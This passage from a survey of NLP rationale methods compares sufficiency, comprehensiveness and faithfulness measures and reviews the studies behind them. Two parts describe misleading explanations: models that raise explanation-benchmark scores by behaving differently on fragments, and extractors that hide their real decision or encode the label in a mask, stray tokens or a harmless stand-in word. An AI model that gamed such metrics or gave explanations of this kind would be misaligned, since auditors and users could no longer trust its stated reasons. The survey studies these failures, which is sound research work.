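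$$\frac{p(\hat{y}|x,z) - p(\hat{y}|x,0)}{p(\hat{y}|x) - p(\hat{y}|x,0)}$$

This is the share of the model's gain in confidence from the full text that it gets from the rationale alone.

The sentence from the previous section, "The plot is thin but the acting is superb throughout", has the top-k rationale "thin acting superb". If the full-text model gives "positive" a probability of .92 on the whole sentence, .55 on the rationale and .50 on an empty input, the ERASER drop is .92 − .55 = .37. The normalised score is (.55 − .50) / (.92 − .50) = .05 / .42, or about .12, so the rationale supplies only about an eighth of the full sentence's gain over an empty input. A FRESH predictor trained on thousands of such fragments might give "positive" a probability of .90 on the same rationale. If it does about as well on the rest of the test set, the rationales easily pass the test with a retrained model,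 even though this one badly fails the test with the fixed model.

Comprehensiveness may add further information. If deleting the three words lowers the full-text model's score to .60, the drop is .32 and the normalised score is .32 / .42, or about .76. The rationale would then be largely necessary but far from sufficient for the same model.

Normalisation fixed the problem with the Wikipedia comments by giving the "no attack" rationales a much lower sufficiency score. It also removed a gap in comprehensiveness between the two labels on FEVER, which suggests that the gap came from the model's default prediction. But the correction depends heavily on the model's output for the empty input. If the full-text model in the invented case gave that input .20 instead of .50, with nothing else changed, the normalised score would be .35 / .72, or about .49. The score is undefined when the null difference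 is zero.

Scores also vary between models. Carton and colleagues scored human rationales on six datasets with four kinds of classifier. On five of the six, the rationales were less sufficient for RoBERTa, generally the most accurate classifier, than for the much simpler logistic regression or random forest. The raw score can favour weak models, because a model that is never very confident can't lose much confidence when given only the rationale. RoBERTa's scores also kept fluctuating during training after its accuracy had levelled off, so two equally accurate versions of one classifier may produce different scores for the same rationale.

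Sufficiency also does not penalise padding, since a rationale consisting of the entire text is perfectly sufficient and perfectly comprehensive. Carton and colleagues detect padding by deleting random words from a rationale and plotting how fast its scores fall. If half the words can be removed with little loss of sufficiency, many of them were irrelevant or redundant. FRESH prevents the whole text from being selected by fixing the rationale's length, but a 218-word rationale for a film review may still contain a lot of filler.

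### Why a fixed model may misjudge fragments

The full-text model was trained on sentences, and "thin acting superb" is not a sentence. Its output of .55 might mean that the three words carry too little evidence, that the model handles ungrammatical text badly, or that it treats "thin acting" as a criticism, as a person would.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue for a more careful statement of the common objection that, when confidence falls, no one can tell whether information was missing or the input was unfamiliar. They reply that, for one trained model, removing the words caused the output to change, and that a model trained on such fragments would be a different model.

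Their own objection is that the output may reflect factors unrelated to what the model learned from the data. They imagine training BERT to judge the sentiment of single words, then testing a word's importance by replacing it with BERT's mask token, a placeholder for a hidden word. The mask token never appeared in the sentiment data, so the classifier's output on it depends on the model's starting parameters, the training settings and chance. That output is used to compute every word's importance score. Readers expect the score to reflect how the model learned to use evidence, but it also reflects these unrelated factors.

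Sufficiency scores can also be manipulated. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) shows how to raise a model's sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores dramatically without changing its predictions or explanations on ordinary test texts. Rationales and texts with the rationale deleted look different from each other and from whole texts, so a model can behave one way on whole texts and another way on fragments. Ordinary accuracy tests would not reveal the difference, because they contain no fragments.

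Retraining avoids the problem. A FRESH predictor trains on fragments and faces the same kind of fragments in testing, so a poor score can't be blamed on their odd form. (It can still be due to bad selection, as the results for different attribution methods showed.)

Retraining replaces the original model, so the .90 describes a new predictor with its own parameters and does not show how the full-text model used the sentence. If the full-text model relied on a studio's name, as in the earlier example, it is right for a rationale about the acting to score low when tested on that model. A predictor trained on such rationales could still be accurate, because praise for the acting also predicts the label, but its accuracy would not reveal the full-text model's reliance on the studio's name.

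In FRESH, the predictor is the model to explain, so retraining tests the right classifier, and the score shows how much accuracy it loses when its input is restricted to rationales. Hase and colleagues object that EVAL-X, which scores explanations with a separate evaluation model trained on partial inputs, may not measure how faithful an explanation is to the model that does the task. They also note that ROAR, which retrains a model after deleting important features, evaluates large sets of explanations at once and can't judge a single one.

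Their compromise is to train the task model on both whole texts and fragments. For every text in a training batch, they add a copy that keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words, with the same label. The resulting model handles both kinds of input, so users can test it on either. Across six datasets, this lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by an average of only 0.7 points and made the models much more robust to missing words. But the procedure can't correct a score for a classifier that is already in use, because it too produces a different model.

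### Comparing fixed and retrained models on the same rationales

Carton and colleagues directly compared two ways of measuring the sufficiency of human rationales. They trained RoBERTa on full texts and measured its accuracy on full texts and on rationales alone. Then they trained another RoBERTa on the rationales and tested it on rationales.

Retraining improved accuracy on rationales in four of the six datasets, and in three of those four the retrained model also beat the full-text model on full texts. The largest improvement was on e-SNLI, so at least there, the fixed model had made poor use of the rationales. However, some of that gain may come from the length of the human rationales, which is a clue to the label in e-SNLI. Annotators marked nearly 40% of the words when one sentence followed from the other, but only 16% when the sentences were logically unrelated.

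Even with the model held fixed, a drop in confidence was also a poor guide to a drop in accuracy, so accuracy has to be tested separately. On MultiRC, the human rationales scored .85 for sufficiency on Carton and colleagues' scale, meaning the model lost about .15 of its confidence on average, yet it labelled the rationales more accurately than the full passages. On SST, the sufficiency score was almost the same, but accuracy fell. Perhaps the long MultiRC passages contained distracting material, and removing it corrected some predictions while making the model less sure of others.

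### What people can do with a FRESH rationale

Jain and colleagues tested human readers on Movies and MultiRC. They drew 100 test texts for each task and extracted rationales in several ways, including at random. Three paid annotators, recruited online, labelled each rationale and rated their confidence from 1 to 4 and the text's readability from 1 to 5. The majority label counted as the answer. The annotators agreed with one another more than 84% of the time on Movies and 89% on MultiRC.

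| Source of the rationale | Movies: accuracy | Confidence | Readability | MultiRC: accuracy | Confidence | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | .99 | 3.44 | 3.82 | .87 | 3.50 | 4.16 |
| FRESH, contiguous | .92 | 3.31 | 3.88 | .69 | 2.78 | 3.68 |
| FRESH, top-k | .87 | 3.23 | 3.63 | .65 | 2.60 | 2.50 |
| Lei and colleagues, contiguous | .88 | 3.39 | 4.17 | .57 | 2.90 | 3.63 |
| Lei and colleagues, scattered words | .84 | 2.97 | 2.90 | .66 | 2.45 | 2.19 |
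| Random, contiguous | .84 | 3.18 | 3.80 | .65 | 2.85 | 3.49 |
| Random, scattered words | .65 | 2.09 | 2.07 | .58 | 2.56 | 2.39 |

Jain and colleagues conclude that people did about as well with the rationales as the trained predictor, and that FRESH rationales are reasonably plausible. The results with randomly selected text make this less impressive. Annotators were right 84% of the time with a random span covering about 30% of a film review, and 92% with a FRESH span, so most of the accuracy comes from reading a long continuous piece of the review, regardless of its position. Readers were also nearly as confident with the random span. The selection mattered much more when the rationale was made of scattered words, where accuracy was 87% with FRESH and 65% with random words.

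On MultiRC, readers reached .69 accuracy with FRESH spans and .65 with random spans, and they were slightly more confident with the random ones. Accuracy rose to .87 with human rationales, so the passages did contain what readers needed and the FRESH spans often missed it. The study did not test readers on the question and proposed answer alone, so common sense may account for a good part of the .65, and perhaps of the .69 as well.

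One hundred texts are too few to settle differences this small. If the samples were independent, the 95% interval for the FRESH advantage over random spans would run from about −.01 to .17 on Movies and from about −.09 to .17 on MultiRC. All the methods apparently used the same 100 texts, so a text-by-text comparison could be more precise. An advantage of eight reviews would be quite convincing if readers with FRESH spans failed only on reviews where readers with random spans also failed, but the published averages don't show how much the errors overlapped. The 18-point gap between human and FRESH rationales on MultiRC is clear even if the samples are treated as independent.

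Human readers have no trouble with the kind of unfamiliar fragments that disrupt a fixed model's predictions, at least when the fragment is a continuous span. But they also use their own knowledge, so their success is evidence of plausibility, not faithfulness.

### Whether the score predicts what a model can learn

In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) found no reliable connection between a human rationale's sufficiency score and how much a model learns from having that rationale pointed out. A good sufficiency score should predict this benefit, because a model should learn more when the rationale holds most of the evidence for the label.

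Their six datasets cover argument detection, film-review sentiment, hate speech, e-SNLI, and two grammatical or name-spotting tasks that they adapted from word-level labels. In the adapted tasks, a model decides whether a sentence contains, for example, a person's name, and the rationale is the name itself. They split some datasets by topic, label type or annotation rule, which gave fourteen task versions. They trained four models of similar size, three times each: BERT, the newer ModernBERT, and two models that process text from left to right, Pythia and GPT-Neo.

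For each text, Kamp and colleagues computed the ERASER difference between the full text and the rationale, and then ran two training experiments. In the first, they trained a model to mark the rationale words and compared its F1 with that of a baseline that gives every word the most common mark. In the second, they added a term to a classifier's training loss that pushed the last layer's attention weights towards the human rationale, then tested the classifier on full texts. They expected rationales with small ERASER differences to be easier to find and more useful in training.

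Guiding attention raised average performance in six to eight of the fourteen task versions, depending on the model, but many of those gains were inconsistent across training runs. BERT's clearest gain was on arguments about topics absent from training, where F1 rose by 14%. ModernBERT gained 22% on one version of the hate-speech data.

The sufficiency score did not predict where such gains would occur. Across the six datasets, the correlation for BERT was −.49, in the expected direction but far from significant (p = .33). The other models showed weak correlations or none. For marking rationale words, there was no correlation. These results rule out a strong and dependable link, but six datasets are too few to exclude a moderate one.

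Kamp and colleagues then looked at individual texts and found that those with the largest drops tended to receive better predictions. They compared the tenth of texts with the largest drops to the tenth with the smallest or most negative drops. On the argument task where BERT had gained most, the attention-guided BERT was right more often on the large-drop group, by 62 percentage points. The gap was 75 points for GPT-Neo's best task, but only 9 for Pythia and 1 for ModernBERT.

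Part of this pattern follows from how the score is defined. The example from Kamp and colleagues uses the probability of the true label, whereas ERASER uses that of the predicted label. With two labels, the drop can exceed .50 only if the full-text model gave the true label a probability above .50 and so predicted correctly. It can fall below −.50 only if the model gave the true label less than .50 and so predicted wrongly. Kamp and colleagues report exactly these thresholds for BERT on the argument data. The gaps between the extreme groups are therefore weaker evidence about rationales than they appear.

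Their interpretation of the score does not depend on that result. They propose renaming it "contextual impact", because it measures how much the rest of the text changes the prediction once the model has the rationale. In the invented example, the .37 is the effect of adding "The plot is", "but the", "is" and "throughout" to "thin acting superb". Some of the added text is evidence, since "but" marks a contrast, and some is grammar that lets the model connect "thin" with the plot. A drop near zero is equally ambiguous. The rationale may contain all the evidence, the other words may have opposing effects that cancel out, or the model may be giving its default answer to both inputs.

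The size of the drop also depended on the model. BERT's drops on the human rationales were mostly positive, while ModernBERT's were negative overall, so it tended to be more confident without the surrounding text. BERT and Pythia had similar average scores whether the other words were deleted or replaced with a placeholder. But both methods produce unfamiliar inputs, so the similar scores are not evidence that the models handled them sensibly.

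Kamp and colleagues guided a model's attention towards rationales but still gave it the full text, so their results don't directly show whether same-model scores would predict the accuracy of a FRESH predictor, which is trained on rationales alone. Carton and colleagues' results for MultiRC and SST are more relevant to that question. In those results, too, similar scores accompanied different effects on accuracy.

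### When the measures disagree about the same explanation

One might hope that several imperfect measures would at least agree on which of two explanations is better. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that they need not. They compare sufficiency and comprehensiveness with infidelity, which tests attribution scores directly:

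$$\text{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\left[\left(\phi^\top I - [s(x) - s(x-I)]\right)^2\right]$$

Here $s$ is the model's score for its predicted label, $\phi$ is the list of attribution scores, and $I$ is a random change to the input. The scores in $\phi$ predict how far $s$ will fall after the change. Infidelity is the average squared error of that prediction, so lower values are better.

The example has an input with four features, treated here as words. The model's score is 20 with all four present, and removing one word at a time lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1, respectively. Each of three explanations assigns attribution scores to the words, and its two highest-scoring words form its rationale.

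| Attribution scores | Rationale | Infidelity (low is better) | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | words 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | words 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | words 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The first list matches the single-word drops exactly, so it has perfect infidelity. Its rationale, words 1 and 2, is the worst of the three on both other measures, because those words alone score only 1 and deleting them leaves a score of 6. Word 1 matters a great deal when the other three words are present, but much less when only word 2 is. Sufficiency ranks words 2 and 3, which score 7 alone, above words 3 and 4, which score 6. Comprehensiveness reverses that order, since deleting words 2 and 3 leaves a score of 5 and deleting words 3 and 4 leaves only 1. Any two of the three measures therefore rank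 some pair of explanations in opposite orders.

The model in the example is fairly ordinary. Adding a word never lowers its score, and dividing all its scores by 20 turns them into probabilities without changing any ranking. But Shanklin and colleagues built the case by hand, so it proves that reversals can happen without showing how often they do. ERASER's results for film reviews and claims are a less artificial indication of how much a ranking can depend on the measure. On Movies, attention was slightly more sufficient than simple gradients (.097 against .112) but slightly less comprehensive (.129 against .142).

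Shanklin and colleagues explain the disagreement by noting that a rationale doesn't specify what is being claimed about the highlighted text. Highlighting "acting is superb" might mean that the prediction depends on those words, which comprehensiveness tests, or that those words are enough to support it, which sufficiency tests. In their view, someone has to choose both the claim and the comparison input according to what the explanation is for. For notices explaining why a bank refused a loan, they argue for comparing the applicant with someone who barely qualified, because the notice should show where the application fell short. Carton and colleagues' normalisation also involves such a choice, since it uses blank text as the comparison, and it isn't obvious that blank text is the right standard for a film review.

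This account handles the conflict between "enough" and "necessary" well, since both can be true or false of the same model. It does not cover sufficiency measured by retraining, because Shanklin and colleagues limit their framework to tests that change the input and keep the model fixed. Training a FRESH predictor also replaces the model.

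## The view that the rationale is faithful by construction

Jain and colleagues measure whether their rationales are sufficient, but they run no experiment to show that the rationales are faithful because, in their view, the design of FRESH already ensures this. The predictor receives the rationale and no other part of the text, so any text it uses must be in the rationale. This would hold even if its F1 score were low.

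No attribution method can guarantee a faithful rationale for a model that reads the full text. A heatmap is a hypothesis about which words mattered, and researchers have to test it with measures that can contradict one another.

### The argument in formal terms

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, write a system of this kind as

$$m(x) = m_p(m_s(x) \odot x)$$

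Here $m_s$ is the extractor, which turns the text $x$ into a mask, $\odot$ applies the mask to the text, and $m_p$ is the predictor. The guarantee concerns $m_p$ alone. For any mask $z$ and any two texts $x$ and $x'$,

$$z \odot x = z \odot x' \;\Longrightarrow\; m_p(z \odot x) = m_p(z \odot x')$$

If two texts agree on every selected word, the predictor gives them the same output. That is true of any function, since the same input gives the same output. (It does require switching off random components such as dropout, which programs normally do after training.)

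In the sentence "The plot is thin but the acting is superb throughout", the mask 0 0 0 1 0 0 1 0 1 0 keeps "thin acting superb". If someone changes "plot" to "dialogue" or "throughout" to "occasionally" and the mask stays the same, the predictor still receives "thin acting superb", so a probability of .90 for "positive" would not change.

The argument does not depend on how the predictor works. The predictor could be a lookup table or a hundred-layer transformer, because however it mixes its inputs, they all come from the rationale.

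The argument also does not depend on the quality of the attribution scores, because the rationale only has to be faithful "with respect to pred", in Jain and colleagues' words, where pred is the predictor. Even a rule that always kept the first three words would produce faithful rationales in this sense. The predictor might receive "The plot is" and do badly, but it would have used only those words. Better scores make the predictor more accurate but do not change the guarantee.

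### Why the mask has to act on the input

The argument depends on removing the unselected words before the predictor computes anything. In computer vision, *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2025) measures what happens when the removal comes later. It compares two ways of restricting a classifier to the object in a photograph. Early masking removes the background from the input. Late masking runs a network on the whole image and then removes the background positions from its output. By then, the vectors at the object's position may already contain information about the background.

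One of their tests uses photographs of water birds and land birds. In 95% of the training images, the background matches the species. The hardest test images reverse this, for instance by showing a water bird on land. On the worst such group, accuracy was 97.2% with early masking and 84.0% with late masking, even though both classifiers had the true outline of the bird.

Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, found similar leakage between parts of the same bird. They trained linear classifiers to predict attributes of the head or wing from a network's vectors for a single part. With late masking, the classifiers did almost as well using the wrong part as the right one. Some of this could reflect real correlations, since a bird's head and wing colours often go together, so they used early masking as a control, which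 reduced the leakage substantially.

A mask must also be strictly binary, because a weight of .01 on an unwanted word still lets some of its information through. The 2025 vision system adds $-\infty$ to the attention score between any two positions if either is masked out, which makes the attention weight exactly zero. FRESH doesn't need this step, because its predictor receives only the extracted words.

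The distinction matters for systems that merge the extractor and the predictor. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) uses the early layers of a language model as the extractor and the later layers as the predictor. It defines the rationale as the input multiplied by the mask, which preserves the guarantee. If the later layers instead took masked vectors from the early layers, this would be late masking.

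### Three things a rationale might explain

"Why did the model call this review positive?" can be a question about the predictor, about the whole pipeline of extractor and predictor, or about a separate full-text model. In FRESH, the most obvious full-text model to ask about is the support model. A single edit shows how far the guarantee reaches for each. Suppose someone changes "throughout" to "occasionally", a word outside the rationale, with these invented results:

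| To be explained | Effect of the edit | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor, with the mask held fixed | It still receives "thin acting superb" and stays at .90 | The whole effect: there can be none |
| Pipeline | The support model rescores the sentence, "but" overtakes "acting", and the predictor receives "thin but superb" and falls to .70 | Only the route: the edit must have acted through the selection |
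| Support model, used as a classifier | It falls from .92 to .60 | Nothing |

The original rationale was incomplete as an explanation of the pipeline's output. The output depended on "throughout", and a user looking at "thin acting superb" could not have known that. The user can infer that an edit to unselected words can change the output only by changing what the extractor passes on.

This route can be indirect. With the top-k rule, a word can drop out of the rationale because another word's score rose. When $k$ is a fraction of the text's length, adding unselected words can lengthen the rationale, so a predictor that receives 218 words could in principle infer that the review had about 730. With a dataset-wide budget, changing one review can alter the selection in another.

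Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, measured how easily rationales change. They trained two systems on film-review sentences, one by Lei and colleagues and a newer one by Bastings and colleagues, then replaced one word at a time with a near-synonym. Human checkers judged that 91 of 100 sampled edits kept the sentiment. Among edits that left the predicted label unchanged, the rationale changed in 22.6% of cases for the older system and 33.5% for the newer one. In the newer system, about 70% of the words that entered or left the rationale were not the edited word.

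Those experiments did not include FRESH, and they deliberately excluded edits that changed the label. They therefore show that the selection depends on surrounding words, but not how often this changes a decision. The vision system gives some evidence on outputs. Its accuracy was 2.4 points lower on images with random backgrounds than on images with fitting ones, while the accuracy of a classifier that used the whole image was 6.0 points lower. Since the vision system's second stage receives only the selected patches, the remaining drop must come through the selection, either because the first stage picked different patches or because it let some background in.

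On Evidence Inference and MultiRC, the predictor takes both the rationale and the query as input, so the rationale may have had no effect on a given label.

### When the predictor is the right thing to explain

Users of a deployed FRESH system receive the predictor's label, and the rationale shows them what text the predictor read to produce it. The rationale would no longer be guaranteed to be faithful if a company instead deployed the more accurate full-text model and displayed FRESH rationales next to its predictions.

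Jacovi and Goldberg describe several uses for such an explanation. Someone disputing a decision can object that the system ignored certain words, or accept the selection and argue that those words should have led to a different label. A developer can separate the same two kinds of error, which need different repairs. The misclassified overdose in Gupta and colleagues' study shows how this works. The extracted sentences were about the absence of drugs, so the developer knows to look first at the tagger. (Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that hidden decisions by the extractor can undermine these uses.)

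A regulator might ask whether the final classifier received an applicant's gender, which Jain and colleagues give as an example of a sensitive feature that a model might exploit unnoticed. If the rationale is twenty words long, the regulator can read all of it and look for "she" and for indirect clues such as "maternity leave". If neither is there, the classifier did not receive them, whatever its parameters contain. But the regulator can't conclude that gender had no effect on the decision, because the extractor received the whole application.

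People can also edit the predictor's input. In the 2025 vision system, a user who notices that one of the discovered regions regularly captures an irrelevant object can exclude that region from the second stage's input. An operator of FRESH could likewise delete a name from a rationale before the predictor runs. Editing a heatmap does not change the prediction, because the heatmap is not an input to the classifier.

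Short rationales can also save labour. Jain and colleagues suggest giving them to people who classify documents by hand, as they did in their study with human readers. The person then replaces the predictor and, like the predictor, sees only the text the extractor chose.

### What Jain and colleagues concede

Jain and colleagues state that FRESH "cannot readily say why this specific rationale was selected" and that they do not clearly understand how the predictor uses the rationale to reach its label. The selector that produces the rationale and the predictor that receives it both remain black boxes.

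The first limitation is hard to overcome by watching the system work. Zheng and colleagues showed ten examples of a model's selections to graduate students trained in machine learning, then asked them to match rationales to sentences before and after a one-word edit. The students got 45 of 80 right, about what they would get by guessing.

The second means that the guarantee excludes the unselected words but doesn't show that any particular selected word mattered. The predictor might label "thin acting superb" from "superb" alone, and the rationale would look the same. An ordinary full-text classifier also uses nothing outside its input, so by this argument the entire review is a faithful rationale for its prediction. A FRESH rationale is more useful because it is short. Three words leave little doubt about what the predictor used, but the 218-word rationales for long film reviews leave a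 lot. Jain and colleagues acknowledge the related limit that FRESH cannot shorten or extend a rationale once the extractor has chosen it.

Whether this counts as faithfulness depends on the definition. Jain and colleagues require an explanation to reflect the information a model actually used. A short rationale approximately meets that standard, because the predictor could have used only the text in it, though perhaps not all of that text. It does not meet a stricter standard under which an explanation must show the model's reasoning, because they say they do not understand how the predictor reasons.

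### How later papers repeat the claim

Later papers often keep the word "faithful" but drop "with respect to pred". In their out-of-domain study, Chrysostomou and Aletras call select-then-predict models "inherently faithful" because the classifier trains only on rationales, and they distinguish these models from attempts to explain an existing full-text model. However, they define a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning behind a prediction, and training on rationales alone does not establish that. Zhao, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2022), in *On the Impact of Temporal Concept Drift on Model Explanations*, use a similar definition and give the same reason, adding that the classifier discards the rest of the input. Li, He and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification*, write more cautiously that FRESH rationales "are assumed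 to be inherently faithful", but this makes the claim sound like a convention, even though the part about the predictor can be proved.

Other versions of the claim are broader. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* claims a "certification of exclusion", meaning that unselected input makes "no contribution to prediction", and *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* repeats this almost word for word. The claim is true of the predictor but false for the pipeline, as the edit to "throughout" illustrates. Brinner and Zarrieß write that using only the rationale ensures that the selected words "were responsible for the classification". That doesn't follow, because the guarantee rules out the other words without establishing that each selected word had an effect.

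In their 2025 vision paper, Aniraj and colleagues are more careful about what they guarantee. They limit the guarantee to the second stage and claim only that it cannot use information from outside the mask.

*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* also raises the question of whether a rationale that is faithful to a prediction is faithful to the dataset, meaning that it shows what connects the texts to their labels. In one experiment, an extractor was trained only to keep a tenth of each beer review, with no incentive to help prediction. A new predictor trained on the extracted text reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews but did not generalise well to others. The rationales were as faithful to this predictor as any FRESH rationale is to a FRESH predictor, but they were mostly useless as evidence about the beer.

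In the earlier of their two papers, Jacovi and Goldberg warned that inherent interpretability is only a claim until someone verifies it, and that models said to have it should be tested in the same way as any other. The narrow claim about the predictor is easy to verify. A programmer can inspect what the code passes to the predictor, or hold the mask fixed, change the unselected words and check that the output stays the same. Any difference would be a bug. Neither check tests claims about the pipeline or about a full-text model, which need other kinds of evidence.

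## The view that the extractor may already have made the decision

Jacovi and Goldberg argue in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* that an extractor that reads the whole text can decide on the label before it selects any words. It can then select words that lead the predictor to that label, whether or not those words were the basis for its own decision. They accept that the predictor uses nothing outside the rationale, but object that readers take a highlight to mean more than this. Some readers see it as a summary made before anyone knew the answer, and others as evidence for a decision. Nothing in the training stops the extractor from predicting the label too, so a system that seems to fit the summary reading, because it selects first and predicts second, may actually "predict-select-predict", with the predictor only repeating the extractor's decision.

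Training can produce a hidden decision if that decision lowers the training error. Jacovi and Goldberg write of a model with an incentive "to lie", but their argument does not require the model to intend anything.

### Labels carried by the mask or by stray tokens

They call an explanation a Trojan if it carries information about the label in a way its readers would not expect. In the simplest case, the mask itself encodes the label. Suppose the extractor keeps the opening words of every review it has classed as positive and the closing words of every review it has classed as negative. The predictor can learn to go by position and ignore what the words mean. For "The plot is thin but the acting is superb throughout", the rationale "The plot" would stand for positive and "superb throughout" for negative.

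The extractor might also signal its decision through stray tokens, by keeping a comma for one label and a full stop for the other, or by varying the number of capital letters. The absence of evidence can signal a label too. If a news extractor passes on clear signs of sport, business or technology whenever it finds them, the predictor can label everything else as world news, even when the rationale contains nothing about world affairs. Similarly, in the Wikipedia comments that Carton and colleagues studied, the model had learned to treat an empty input as "no attack".

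All these rationales are faithful to the predictor, because it used only what they contain. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that the usual definition of faithfulness is too weak to exclude them.

### A harmless word in place of the real reason

A Trojan explanation often looks odd, which warns readers, but the rationale from a dominant selector, the other failure, looks sensible. An invented example is the review "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Here "Iran" predicts a negative label better than "disappointed" does, because people also write "not disappointed". Annotators would avoid giving "Iran" as a reason, so an extractor trained to imitate their highlights learns to select something else. It predicts "negative" from "Iran" but passes "disappointed" to the classifier. If someone changes "Iran" to "Hawaii", the prediction becomes positive.

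The predictor can rely on "disappointed", even if the word is weak evidence in the full texts, because the extractor's choice of when to select it makes it stronger evidence. Suppose 200 reviews contain "disappointed" and 120 of them, or 60%, are negative. Fifty of the 200 also mention Iran, and 45 of those are negative. If the extractor passes on "disappointed" only when it has also found "Iran", the predictor receives the word from just those 50 reviews, 90% of which are negative. It therefore learns to treat the word as strong evidence of a negative review, which is correct for the rationales it receives.

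Someone disputing this decision would argue about the word "disappointed", and a developer would look for a fault in how the predictor handles disappointment. An auditor searching the rationales for mentions of nationality would find none.

Jacovi and Goldberg's other example is a long, mixed review of a plastic book holder, which two imaginary systems both label positive. One system shows only the word "nice" as its rationale, and the other shows a selection that summarises the review. Suppose a user wants to know whether the product's sturdiness affected the decision. The user can't tell from "nice", because the extractor may have used every point in the review to choose a word that left the predictor little to decide. The summary doesn't settle the question either, though it seems safer because the predictor apparently had something to weigh. An extractor that has already decided can also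 produce a selection that looks balanced.

### What the mask alone gives away

Both examples are fictional. Jacovi and Goldberg tested whether real systems allow such signals by training a recurrent network to guess a system's decision from its mask alone, without the words. They tested FRESH and the jointly trained systems of Lei and colleagues and of Bastings and colleagues. A dash means training did not converge.

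| Dataset | Chance | FRESH | Lei and colleagues | Bastings and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (2 labels) | 50.0 | 52.2 | 59.7 | 62.8 |
| AGNews (4 labels) | 25.0 | 35.4 | 41.4 | 42.4 |
| IMDB (2 labels) | 50.0 | 54.2 | 69.1 | – |
| Evidence Inference (3 labels) | 33.3 | 38.9 | 33.5 | – |
| 20News (20 labels) | 5.0 | 11.1 | – | 9.5 |
| Elec (2 labels) | 50.0 | 58.4 | 60.8 | – |

FRESH's masks beat chance on every dataset, though usually by less than those of the joint systems. Jacovi and Goldberg write that this result does not prove that the predictor uses the mask, but "there is no guarantee that it doesn't".

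Even that depends on what the figures measure, and the caption of their table gives only "performance". If the figures are accuracies, the table's chance level is too low, because it assumes that every answer is equally common. In the Evidence Inference test set that Jain and colleagues used, the three labels make up 39%, 35% and 26% of the examples. Always guessing the most common label would be right about 39% of the time, which matches the 38.9 achieved with the mask. If the figures are macro F1, the same strategy would score only about 19, and 38.9 would be good evidence of a signal. Either way, the comparison is approximate, because the network guesses the system's decisions, which may be more or less evenly divided than the true labels, and the paper does not report how they are divided.

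AGNews is a safer case. Its four topics are equally common, and a predictor with a macro F1 of about .91 has to assign them in roughly equal numbers, so guessing the same topic every time would be about 25% accurate. On SST-2, FRESH is only 2.2 points above the 50% expected by chance. That difference may be noise, since the standard error in a test on a thousand sentences would be about 1.6 points.

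A second problem, which also affects AGNews, is that a mask reveals the length of the text because it has one digit for every word. If stories on some topics tend to be longer, the network can score above chance without learning anything from which words were selected. Random masks over the same texts would have shown how much this matters, but the experiment did not include them.

Their other test comes closer to having such a control. Jacovi and Goldberg counted the words, capital letters, and several punctuation marks, such as commas, full stops, dashes and brackets, in each rationale. They trained a small network to predict the system's decision from these counts, and compared it with a network given the same counts for the full text.

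| Dataset | Counts from full text | FRESH | Lei and colleagues | Bastings and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 41.4 | 43.3 | 46.8 | 47.7 |
| IMDB | 51.2 | 52.5 | 57.8 | – |
| 20News | 8.9 | 12.5 | – | 9.7 |
| Elec | 56.4 | 57.7 | 60.4 | – |

The decision could be predicted slightly better from every system's rationales than from the full text. The gain was 1.2 to 3.6 points with FRESH and 4.0 to 6.6 with Lei and colleagues' system. But on AGNews, the counts from the full text scored 41.4, well above the 35.4 that FRESH's masks reached in the first test. Crude properties of a story clearly help identify its topic, and text length alone might explain much of what the masks seemed to reveal.

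The gains in the second test are also hard to interpret. The three systems make different decisions, but the table has only one baseline per dataset, and the paper does not explain which system's decisions that baseline predicts. A gain also doesn't have to come from a code. A rationale full of capital letters may list the players in a football match, and the predictor may have used their names.

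So the two tests don't establish much about FRESH. They suggest that its selections carry less stray information than those of jointly trained systems, as one would expect from its design.

### A rationale of one word or two

In *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, Zheng and colleagues describe a system in which the extractor clearly makes the decision. An ordinary classifier reads the whole review. If it predicts "positive", a rule keeps the first word of the review, and if it predicts "negative", the rule keeps the first two. A second classifier then learns to reproduce the first one's prediction from the words the rule kept.

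For the running example, the rationale is "The" or "The plot". The second classifier uses only the rationale and only has to count its words, so it can match the first classifier exactly and lose no accuracy. Yet a reader can't learn from the rationale why the review counts as positive, because the reasons are all inside the first classifier.

No one would accept "The" as an explanation, so Zheng and colleagues then disguise the system. The new rule keeps the three most positive words if the first classifier predicts "positive" and the three most negative words if it predicts "negative". It scores words by their closeness to a list of words with known sentiment. In the running example, it would keep "superb" and two other favourable words, or "thin" and two other unfavourable ones, and either set would look reasonable. Finally, a developer could train one neural network to imitate the first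 classifier and the rule together. The system would behave as before, but the first prediction would no longer be a separate step in the code.

Longer rationales would not help. The extractor could include all the relevant text as well as the original signal, and the predictor could still rely on the signal.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that a rationale explains a prediction only if people also understand how the extractor chose it. They compare the rationale to the vector that an image classifier passes to its final layer. That vector also condenses the input, and the output depends only on it, but researchers don't call it an explanation. The comparison is slightly unfair because people can read a rationale and check that a given word is absent from it. But how the extractor selects the rationale is as opaque as how the classifier produces the vector, and Jain and colleagues concede that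 selection in FRESH is opaque. The two groups disagree about whether an explanation of the predictor alone is worth having.

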